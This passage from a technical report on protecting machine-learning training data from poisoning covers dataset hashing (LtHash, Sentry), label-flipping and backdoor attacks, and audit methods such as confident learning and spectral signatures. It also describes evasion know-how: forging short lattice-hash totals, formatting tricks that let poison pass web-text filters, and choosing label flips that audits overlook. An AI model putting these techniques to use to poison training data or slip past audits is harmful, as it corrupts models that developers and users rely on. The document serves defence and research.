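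One solution is to load the full list of record hashes first and check that list against the signed root. The training program can then look up each record's hash by record number, whatever order the records arrive in, and reject an altered record before the model trains on it. The list takes 32 gigabytes for a billion records, which is small enough for many developers to store, but every machine that loads data needs access to it.

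### A hash that ignores order

Lattice hashing needs much less memory because it adds the record hashes together, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. It is named after the mathematical problems its security rests on. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version called LtHash, which the company used to check copies of a constantly changing database.

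LtHash turns each record into a list of 1,024 16-bit numbers, which takes up 2 kilobytes. To combine two records, a program adds the numbers in matching positions on their lists. Any sum that reaches 65,536 wraps around to zero.

Facebook's example is a database with three rows: apple, orange and banana. If row 2 changes from orange to peach, a computer subtracts the hash of "row 2, orange" from the sum of the row hashes and adds the hash of "row 2, peach", without reading the other rows. Merkle trees also allow quick updates, but Facebook rejected them because every computer receiving updates would have needed to keep the whole tree in memory.

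The hashes need to cover the row numbers as well as the contents. If they covered only the contents, swapping two rows wouldn't change the total. Adding 65,536 copies of the same poisoned record wouldn't change it either, because each of the 1,024 numbers would wrap around to its original value.

The eight road signs show how a sum works with shuffled data from two suppliers. Suppose one supplier provided records 0 to 3 and the other records 4 to 7. Adding up each supplier's leaves and keeping the last two digits gives 82 for the first and 62 for the second, and each supplier signs its total. The trainer then loads the records in random order and keeps a running total for each supplier. The last column shows what happens if someone has flipped the label of record 5, which changes its leaf from 90 to 44.

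| Batch | Records loaded | Supplier 1's total | Supplier 2's total | Supplier 2's total after the label flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 0, 5 | 14 | 25 | 79 |
| 2 | 3, 7, 1 | 99 | 1 | 55 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 82 | 62 | **16** |

The altered record arrives in the first batch, but the trainer can't detect it until the last batch arrives, because until then there is no signed value to compare with the running total.

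### Sentry

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses lattice hashing to check datasets during training. The system runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most large models. Each supplier signs the total of the record hashes in its dataset. As a batch of records reaches the GPU's memory, Sentry hashes each record and adds the hash to a running total for that record's supplier. It does this before cropping, rotating or resizing the images and passing them to the model, so these changes don't affect the totals. After the last batch, Sentry verifies the suppliers' signatures.

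Sentry can also check a finished model, using either a lattice hash or a Merkle tree. It does the hashing on the GPU partly because some systems can copy data straight from storage to the GPU without going through the CPU. The GPU in the tests received its data through the CPU's memory, so the tests didn't measure the full benefit of direct copying.

Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU. The GPU authenticated models up to 269 times faster and datasets up to 180 times faster. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing the data was up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text, partly because the GPU also took over work other than authentication.

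The speedup depends heavily on the hash function. The 269-fold figure came from hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the largest speedup was 30-fold.

The CPU also hashed the model as one long sequence. Gan and Ghodsi report that this could take up to 26 seconds for the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL. Meiklejohn and colleagues split large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashed them in parallel on a server with 128 virtual processors, which took about one second for a 30-gigabyte model. The machines and hash functions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but much of Sentry's advantage probably comes from hashing many pieces at once, which CPUs can do too.

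Sentry shows that checking data during training can take little time. With batches of 32 records, authentication took up 13% of the data-processing time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU. Increasing the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 added only 15% to the authentication time.

The test datasets were small. They were CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels (about 154 megabytes), and about 40,000 short passages from HellaSwag, a set of language questions. The images in LAION-5B take up over a million times as much space as CIFAR10's. The method should still work at that scale because the running totals don't grow with the dataset, but nobody has shown how fast it would be.

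### Weaknesses in Sentry's design

Gan and Ghodsi describe each record's hash as covering the raw data, such as the pixels of an image. The label is stored beside the hash but isn't hashed. If Sentry works exactly as they describe, someone could flip every label in a dataset without changing its total. Including the label in the hash would be a simple fix.

A less obvious problem is that Sentry's totals are short, at 64 bytes compared with 2 kilobytes for Facebook's. For an ordinary hash, 64 bytes would be more than enough, but sums are easier to forge because an attacker can change many records slightly until the differences cancel out. In 2002, the cryptographer David Wagner published a fast way to search for such combinations. With it, an attacker who can vary enough records can forge an *n*-bit total in roughly 2^(2√*n*) steps.

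Facebook's totals have 16,384 bits, so this attack would take about 2²⁵⁶ steps, which is impossible in practice. Sentry's totals have 512 bits, so the attack would take about 2⁴⁵ steps, or closer to 2⁴⁷ with only 50,000 images to vary, as in CIFAR10. A computing cluster could carry out 2⁴⁷ steps. Longer totals would make the attack impractical, but Sentry would have more numbers to add, so its published speeds might no longer apply.

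Hashing the pixels could also cause false alarms. CIFAR10 stores its pixels directly, but most web images are compressed, and two programs can decompress the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. A supplier and a trainer using different programs might then get different hashes from identical files. Hashing the compressed files would avoid this.

Even if all of this were fixed, a mismatched total would reveal tampering only after the model had learned from the altered data. After a short fine-tuning run, the trainer can discard the result and start again from a saved copy of the model. Doing the same after months of pretraining could waste a great deal of money, and the total wouldn't show which record to remove.

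The check would never produce a result for some training runs, because the signed total covers every record exactly once, and developers often use only part of a large dataset or repeat some sources more often than others. These developers need a signed hash for each record. Gan and Ghodsi estimate that storing these hashes would add 5% to the size of HellaSwag and 6.5% to that of CIFAR10. Checking records individually would also let developers discard a bad record before training on it.

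### When most of the changes are innocent

All these methods treat any change as a failure. That suits a stored copy of a dataset, which shouldn't change, but it works badly for images that each trainer downloads from the original websites. In the Conceptual Captions test, a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images that were still online but had changed, leaving a third of the original dataset.

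A trainer worried mainly about people buying expired domains could use a narrower rule and discard changed images only if the domain has a new owner. Carlini and colleagues used a similar rule to search Conceptual Captions for attacks, looking for domains with more than 10 images, altered content and a recent purchase date. Using exact hashes, they found three suspicious domains. One belonged to an advertiser they had already identified, and the other two still had their original owners, whose registrations had briefly lapsed.

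This rule would have kept nearly all the images that changed for innocent reasons. But it wouldn't detect an attacker who broke into a website, or an owner who deliberately replaced their own pictures. Purchase records can also be misleading, as those two domains show.

Storing the images centrally would avoid the problem, because the trainer would download the same files the maintainer hashed. The maintainers of one large collection, YFCC100M, do this. For most web-scale datasets, storage costs and copyright rule it out.

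### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is meant to change little or not at all when a picture is resized or compressed again. A common method shrinks the picture to a small grey square and takes 64 measurements of its broad patterns of light and dark. It then records whether each measurement is above or below the median, which gives a 64-bit hash. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes and accepts the new picture if the count is small.

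This would recover many of the 1.8 million changed images in Conceptual Captions. Carlini and colleagues used a related comparison when they searched for attacks, with a model called CLIP to measure how similar two pictures were. The comparison flagged only the advertiser's domain. It did not flag the two domains whose owners had only re-encoded their images.

A perceptual hash has to ignore small differences, so it can fail to detect poison that consists entirely of them. An attacker could make faint changes like Nightshade's to a picture, and the altered version might still match the original's perceptual hash.

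An attacker can also start with a different picture and adjust its pixels until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Researchers have repeatedly fooled perceptual hashes this way. The method doesn't work against SHA-256 because the attacker can't tell whether a change has brought the hash closer to a match.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack. They count COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million captioned images, among the datasets without cryptographic protection, even though it comes with perceptual hashes. Still, a perceptual hash can catch careless replacements, such as the advertisements served from one expired domain. A trainer could accept exact matches immediately and send images that match only perceptually for closer inspection.

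### Hashes that nobody checks

Publishing hashes achieves little unless download programs check files against them. The maintainers of PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes but no official download program, so other people wrote the scripts, and most of these scripts didn't check the hashes. The one popular FaceScrub script that did so checked them automatically, but PubFig users had to run a separate program after downloading to check theirs.

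These scripts probably left out the check because a download without it gives a complete dataset and no error message. Running the check may discard most of the images and will almost never find an attack.

Current software often lets the user choose whether to verify hashes, as img2dataset does. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* describes a setting that controls which checks its library runs on a downloaded dataset. The default, "basic checks", leaves out the hashes of the downloaded files to save time.

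Published hashes can reveal changes only to the data they cover. LAION-5B's maintainers released one version with hashes of each image's address and caption. Those hashes could reveal a changed caption but not a replaced picture.

The image hashes that LAION-400M's maintainers later added may miss some replaced images. Carlini and colleagues write that the original image files weren't saved, so those hashes probably come from a more recent download. If so, they protect trainers only against replacements made after that download. An image replaced between the dataset's release in 2021 and that download would pass the check, because the list would contain the replacement's hash.

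## Auditing labels for tampering

Dahme changed 48 labels in a set of about 9,600 traffic recordings, and the resulting model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. If nobody hashed the manifest before the change, someone has to audit the labels to find the false ones.

### Forty-eight trucks

The recordings were made at road junctions in Melbourne, Australia. About 8,100 (84.4%) were of cars and 260 (2.7%) of trucks. Dahme picked truck recordings at random from the training data and relabelled them as cars, leaving the sound unchanged. Flipping 48, 96 or 192 labels had about the same effect.

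Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a white square to the spectrogram of each relabelled truck. The model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not their spectrograms had the square, so the trigger was redundant.

Overall accuracy barely moves in an attack like this because it is an average over the classes, weighted by their share of the test data. Suppose a class makes up a share β of the test data, and the attack lowers the model's accuracy on that class from *a* to *b* without affecting the others. Then:

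loss of overall accuracy = β × (*a* − *b*) ≤ β

The loss can't exceed β because *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0. If trucks are 2.7% of the test data, a model that went from recognising every truck to recognising none would lose 2.7 points.

Attacks on rare classes can sometimes be detected from overall accuracy, although Dahme concludes that they are "provably invisible" there, whatever the model or method. An attack that also damages other classes can lower overall accuracy by more than β, and a small loss may still be noticeable. The figure of 94.87% is 37 out of 39, which suggests that the test set had 39 trucks among roughly 1,440 recordings. With that many recordings, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.9 points, so a drop of 2.6 points could well be noticed.

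The experiment is also weak evidence for how few flips an attacker needs. Dahme tested one small neural network with three random seeds. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips changed the labels of 26% of them. The largest attack supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training data contained. The clean model was only 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "car".

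The reported results are also hard to reconcile. Dahme writes that the clean model classified almost no trucks as cars. If it recognised them correctly, misclassifying them after the poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't change. Either the clean model was already mistaking most trucks for something else, such as buses, or the poisoned model happened to improve on other vehicles. It is also odd that 48 flipped labels were enough when nearly three quarters of the training trucks kept their correct label. Perhaps the clean model could barely tell trucks from cars, in which case the figure reported for it is wrong. A table of the clean model's errors by class would settle this.

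The arithmetic of β still holds, and it explains why targeted flips are harder to notice than indiscriminate ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested indiscriminate flips on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point, so even crude attacks don't always show up in a model's accuracy.

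### Comparing versions and counting classes

The easiest check is to compare the manifest, record by record, with an earlier version that the auditor trusts. Dahme's attack would appear as 48 changed lines, all from truck to car. Maintainers also correct labels, so the auditor needs to know who made each change and why. The comparison can't detect tampering in new records or flips already in the trusted version.

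The auditor next counts the records in each class. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars cuts the number of trucks by 18%, from 260 to 212, but raises the number of cars by only 0.6%. The change is therefore easier to notice in the rare class, provided the auditor knows roughly how many trucks to expect. An attacker could keep both counts the same by also relabelling 48 cars as trucks.

A table of errors by class, which Dahme recommends, would have exposed the attack, since the poisoned model recognised at most a few of the 39 test trucks. But the test labels have to come from someone the attacker couldn't influence. If the attacker had also relabelled the test trucks as cars, the model's "car" answers for them would have counted as correct. The table also misses most backdoors, because ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger.

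### Relabelling a random sample

An auditor with no earlier version to trust can draw records at random and ask people to label them again. If a share *q* of the records have flipped labels, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − *q*, and *m* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. The chance of meeting at least one flip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

When *q* is 0.5%, as in Dahme's smallest attack, 600 records give a 95% chance, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For small values of *q*, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*q* records.

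Reviewers also miss some of the flipped labels they check. If they miss a share *k*, *q* in the formula becomes *q* × (1 − *k*). The last column of the table assumes they miss 40%.

| Records sampled | Share flipped or poisoned | Sample needed if reviewers miss none | Sample needed if they miss 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,600 recordings, 48 flipped | 0.5% | 600 | 1,000 |
| 960 recordings from one supplier, with all 48 flips | 5% | 60 | 100 |
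| 100 million documents, 250 poisoned | 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 2 million |

The second row shows the benefit of sampling each supplier separately. An attacker who controls one supplier has to put all the flipped labels in that supplier's records, where auditors will find them with a much smaller sample.

The third row uses the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. At one minute per document, one person working full time would take about ten years to read 1.2 million documents. Random sampling is practical for a labelled dataset of moderate size, but not for finding a few hundred documents in a web-scale corpus.

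### Hiding the old label from reviewers

Reviewers should label each record without seeing its existing label, because people tend to agree with a suggestion. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators who saw a proposed class for an object accepted it too readily. To measure this bias, the researchers had 11 people label 1,000 random objects from each dataset without seeing a proposed class.

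AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a language model corrected 21.6% of wrong labels when it judged the items alone, but only 11.3% when it also saw information that included the earlier label. The format of that information changed as well, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

People are also bad at noticing things that rarely appear. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when no more than 10% of images contain one. In a simulated baggage check in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

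These studies involved searching images, so their miss rates may not apply to checking labels. Asking reviewers "What is this?" instead of "Is this label wrong?" may help, because they are no longer looking for rare errors. But trucks are rare in Dahme's data with either question, and a reviewer who hears one car after another may start answering "car" out of habit.

An auditor can counter this by mixing in extra recordings known to be trucks. In one series of laboratory experiments, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. Even if known trucks don't make the reviewers more alert, the auditor can use them to measure how many trucks the reviewers miss, which gives a value for *k*.

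A second reviewer helps too. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the flipped labels independently, both miss only 16%. In practice the figure will be higher, because reviewers tend to miss flipped labels on the same recordings.

### Annotators, batches and dates

When several people have labelled each record, the auditor can look for suspicious annotators without collecting new labels. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had eight of them classify each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. In the first two batches of 1,000 posts, a measure of agreement was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.7975.

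The researchers found that several of the busiest workers were labelling posts without reading them, although all of them had met the usual requirements of a 98% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks. They removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time, had the affected posts relabelled, and then restricted the work to an approved list. Agreement across the approved workers' batches was still only 0.740, so a low overall score isn't a reliable sign of bad workers.

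*Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) describes a way to spot careless workers without measuring their agreement with others. For each batch, the researchers looked at how often each of the 25 busiest workers used each label, since careless workers often picked at random or used only one or two labels. They then compared each worker's labels with the majority's and found that most workers with low agreement had already stood out in the first check.

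A careful attacker could pass both checks. Suppose someone labels 2,000 of Dahme's recordings, including 54 trucks, and calls 48 of the trucks cars. If their other labels are right, they agree with an honest majority 97.6% of the time. The attack becomes obvious only when the auditor looks at this person's truck labels separately and sees that 48 of 54 are wrong.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 makes this kind of comparison automatically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that the method estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It can start from the majority vote on each record to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one class for another. It then recalculates the likely true labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

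The method can fail when attackers supply most of the labels for a record. It also has little evidence about each account if 24 accounts flip two labels each. The dates may help more in that case, for instance if all 24 accounts submitted their false labels on the same evening. The auditor should also compare the manifest with the annotators' original answers. If three people answered "truck" and the manifest lists "car", someone changed the label after they had finished.

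Annotators who consistently disagree with others may still be doing good work, since people from different backgrounds may honestly disagree about whether a post is hateful. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates separate labels for different groups of annotators to preserve such differences while discounting spam. This has a drawback for security audits, because a coordinated group of attackers could look like a group with its own opinion.

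### Confident learning

Most labelled datasets come with only one label per record and no information about who supplied it. An auditor can still train a model on the data and look for labels that disagree with its predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely used way to do this:

1. Divide the records into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
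2. For each class, take all the records with that label and average the probabilities that the models gave to it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count each record under the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the record out.
4. Flag every record that counts under a different class from its label.

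Here is an invented example with eight recordings:

| Recording | Given label | Probability of car | Probability of truck | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 0.95 | 0.05 | car |
| 2 | car | 0.90 | 0.10 | car |
| 3 | car | 0.85 | 0.15 | car |
| 4 | car | 0.30 | 0.70 | **truck** |
| 5 | truck | 0.20 | 0.80 | truck |
| 6 | truck | 0.25 | 0.75 | truck |
| 7 | truck | 0.40 | 0.60 | neither |
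| 8 | truck | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |

The threshold for cars is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The threshold for trucks is the average of 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, which is 0.65. Recording 4 has the label "car", but its truck probability of 0.70 is above the truck threshold, so the method flags it. Recording 8 has the label "truck" and a car probability of 0.55, so a simple comparison of labels and predictions would flag it. Confident learning doesn't, because 0.55 is well below the car threshold.

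Separate thresholds are useful when one class is rare, since models often give rare classes low probabilities even when those classes are correct. The method also estimates how many labels are wrong overall by scaling up the counts to include the records it left out, so the two recordings it counted as trucks represent all four with that label. In this example, it estimates that one label in eight is wrong.

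Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. That is a reasonable approximation for tired annotators, who will confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. But an attacker can choose particular records to mislabel, which breaks this condition. If the attacker changes the label on every truck, no model can learn what a truck is from this data, so the method has nothing to compare the labels with. The method also can't find poisoned records whose labels are correct.

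### Error rates in well-known datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied how common wrong labels are in ten popular datasets. They used confident learning to flag labels that might be wrong, then showed each flagged example to five people. For the two largest datasets, they showed people only a random sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five people agreed with it.

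| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels that reviewers judged wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | sounds | 90% | 1.35% |
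| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the examples that the method didn't flag. On average, about half of the flagged labels were right. Many of those examples were unusual, such as a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. An auditor who deleted everything flagged would lose the unusual examples that a model most needs, so it is better to have people review the flagged examples first.

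The reviewers in this study saw both the existing label and the one the method suggested, which may have influenced them. An auditor checking for tampering could hide both labels from reviewers and mix the flagged records with ordinary ones.

### Honest mistakes that look like attacks

Dahme's poisoning rate of 0.5% is about the same as the rate of accidental errors in CIFAR-10, and a twentieth of the rate in QuickDraw. If 3.3% of a dataset's labels are accidental errors and 0.5% were deliberately flipped, a random sample of 600 records would contain about 20 accidental errors and three flipped labels. A wrong label is therefore weak evidence that anyone attacked the data.

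The extra errors are also hard to detect. Suppose an auditor knows that the error rate without tampering is exactly 3.3% and wants to detect an increase to 3.8%. Even with perfect reviewers, the auditor would need to check about 8,300 records to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Tampering is harder to detect in subjective tasks, where labellers often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several AI models judge examples from BeaverTails, a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. Any two of the models disagreed on 10–20% of the examples, so between 3,000 and 6,000 of the 30,000 labels could depend on which model did the labelling. An attack on 0.5% of the labels would change about 150.

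Attackers usually flip labels in one direction, and honest annotators' mistakes usually run in one direction too. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each in one of 16 categories. Seven volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the researchers concluded that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of the 3,878 pages they moved out of the "letter" category, 84% were memos. An auditor who found the same pattern in a dataset from an untrusted supplier might reasonably suspect an attack.

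The volunteers knew each page's label and only had to decide whether it fitted, so they may have accepted some wrong ones. An earlier check of a random sample of the training pages also gave a slightly lower error rate than the full review. The researchers suggest that people notice some mistakes only after seeing many similar pages.

Confident learning missed most of the bad labels in this dataset. The researchers applied it to the 40,000 test pages using 11 different models. The review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of these pages, but the method's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, and it flagged only 10.5–22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels. Because the same mistakes recurred throughout the dataset, the models had learned them as if they were rules. An attacker who flips labels in a consistent pattern could have the same effect.

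An auditor can fix a wrong label without knowing the motive behind it, but the motive matters when deciding whether to trust the supplier's other data. The labels alone rarely reveal it. The history of the records provides better evidence, such as a group of labels flipped from one account or a manifest that doesn't match what the annotators submitted.

### Audits that rely on a poisoned model

Developers sometimes save time by auditing labels with the model they trained on them. This fails if the model has memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers until the classifiers reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in their training data. When they then looked for labels that disagreed with the model's predictions, they found at most 1% of the errors in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with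 40% wrong labels.

The researchers recovered some of this information by calculating, for each example, which of the model's parameters further training would change most. They then compared that pattern with the average for each class. A cat labelled "dog" produces an unusual pattern for a dog, even after the model has learned to classify it as one. They flagged an example if its pattern fitted better when they changed its label to the closest other class.

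On the same four combinations of model and dataset, this method found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Confident learning performed about as well overall, because its predictions come from models that haven't seen the label in question. However, it required training four more models. Li and colleagues tested random errors and mistakes by human annotators, not attacks.

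An audit can miss flipped labels that share a pattern, even if the model checking each label never trained on it, because the model can learn the pattern from other records. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested audits against FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP uses models trained on ordinary backdoored images to choose which labels to flip. The researchers flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. In one version, the resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

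The first method tried was a neighbour check. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the check compares the image's label with the labels of the 20 images whose features are most similar. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

In a version of the attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the check scored only 0.546 with features from the poisoned model. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels, and 0.995 with features from a model trained on the correct labels. The last result shows that the first score was low because the poisoned model had learned the flipped labels.

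But a high score doesn't guarantee a safe model. The researchers tested several checks, all using features from DINOv2. For each attack, they used each check to delete the same number of suspicious images (2,981 or 2,728, depending on the attack) and then retrained the model. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

| Check | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.7% | 94.7% |
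| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Neighbour check | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Comparison with the average image features of each class | 0.2% | 25.7% |

For the attack on dogs, confident learning had a slightly better ranking score than the comparison with class averages (0.959 against 0.951), but left more than twice as much of the attack intact. The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, while deletion affects only the few thousand at the top of the list, where confident learning placed fewer of the flipped labels. An auditor who has any idea what the trigger might be should therefore retrain the model and test it. Even a model trained on correct labels mistook 6.1% of dogs with the wave pattern for cats, so the auditor shouldn't expect an error rate of zero.

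The class-average comparison was the best check but also the easiest to evade. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose flips that it would overlook, it found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Hiding the flips made the attack much weaker, though. In another test, on dogs and cats, such attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even without an audit. The attacker in these tests could choose which labels to flip but couldn't change the rest of the attack, so a more capable one might do better.

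For the checks that used DINOv2, computing the features took only about 8% as long as training the classifier once. But CIFAR-10 is an easy case for these checks, because DINOv2 was trained on web images that resemble CIFAR-10's and can already sort CIFAR-10 into its classes with 96.3% accuracy. Nobody has shown that the same approach would work on medical scans or satellite images, which may be absent from such a model's training data.

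## Searching for poisoned examples without wrong labels

Auditing labels can't detect clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters an example but keeps its correct label, because a reviewer who relabels the example will choose the same label. Label audits also can't check most of the text used to train language models, because it has no labels.

Suppose an attacker makes faint changes to a photograph of a dog. People still see a dog, but the picture resembles a cat in the model's internal features, and training on it may teach the model to call some cats dogs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions checking an image's nearest neighbours as a defence. An image labelled "dog" stands out if its nearest neighbours are cats, as long as the resemblance also appears in the auditor's model. Auditors need other signs for plain text.

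### Filters and duplicate detection

The checks that take the least compute use only the raw data. A filter applies fixed rules, and often a small trained quality model, to each document, then keeps or discards it. Developers built these filters to remove bad writing, so the filters tend to keep well-written false text.

Zhang and colleagues ran the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, through two such quality models. One gave it a higher average score than ordinary text from the FineWeb corpus (1.21 against 1.14). The other accepted 42.6% of it but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Most of the text reads like technical documentation, which these models score highly. Filtering the code barely reduced the share of programs with errors, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

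Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check facts, program behaviour and the outside software that code relies on. In their own data, however, a simple check that flagged every program trying to load software the researchers couldn't identify would flag only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 10.0% of programs in a public collection of real code. Six language models were also unreliable when they looked for the same errors as the human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

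Another common filter discards text with high perplexity. This should catch gibberish, but Poison Fountain's text was easier to predict than FineWeb's, with a median perplexity of 31 against 42.

Duplicate detection compares phrases across documents and removes documents that share most of their phrases. It works on poison that repeats the same text. One home-made crawler trap reused its pages under many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 copies contained only 55 distinct documents. But duplicate detection would have removed only 16 of 525 copies from Poison Fountain and the crawler trap Nepenthes, which write new text for each page. Graf and colleagues also found that a duplicate filter made no difference to planted comments, probably because each one was on a different page.

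An attacker can test poison against public filters before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues found that one small formatting change raised the share of meaningless pages that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments' survival rate didn't improve significantly. The results probably differ because a commenter controls only a few lines of a page, whereas the owner of a crawler trap controls all of it.

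### Spectral signatures

Other methods look at how a trained model represents the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, started from the idea that a model puts poisoned images in a class for a different reason from the clean ones. It recognises a bird by its shape, but it recognises a mislabelled plane by the trigger. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole untrusted dataset.
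2. For each class, take the features *R*(*xᵢ*) of every image *xᵢ* and subtract the class average *R̄*.
3. Find *v*, the direction in which the results vary most. (In mathematical terms, *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred features.)
4. Give each image an outlier score, τᵢ = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the auditor expects in a class, and train a new model on the rest.

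Here is an invented class of six images labelled "bird", with two features each:

| Image | Features | After subtracting the average, (3, 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 6) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 6) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 6 (a plane with a trigger) | (8, 5) | (5, 0) | **25** |

The first feature varies most, so *v* is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the first number in the third column. Real models have many more features, and *v* usually mixes them.

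Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. When the model had learned the backdoor well, the method removed all or nearly all of the poison. It did worse when the model had learned the backdoor less well. In one test the attack succeeded 74.2% of the time, and the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images. Retraining still cut the success rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without the poison.

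The method deletes images even from an unpoisoned dataset, so a deletion is not evidence of an attack. With a limit of 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes. That is 3,750 images in total, or 7.5% of the dataset, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. Removing them did little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned examples in a class is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages need to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 245σ apart with 0.01%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the formula suggests why rare poison is hard to find. Attackers may not need much poison. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in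 Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models of computer code succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

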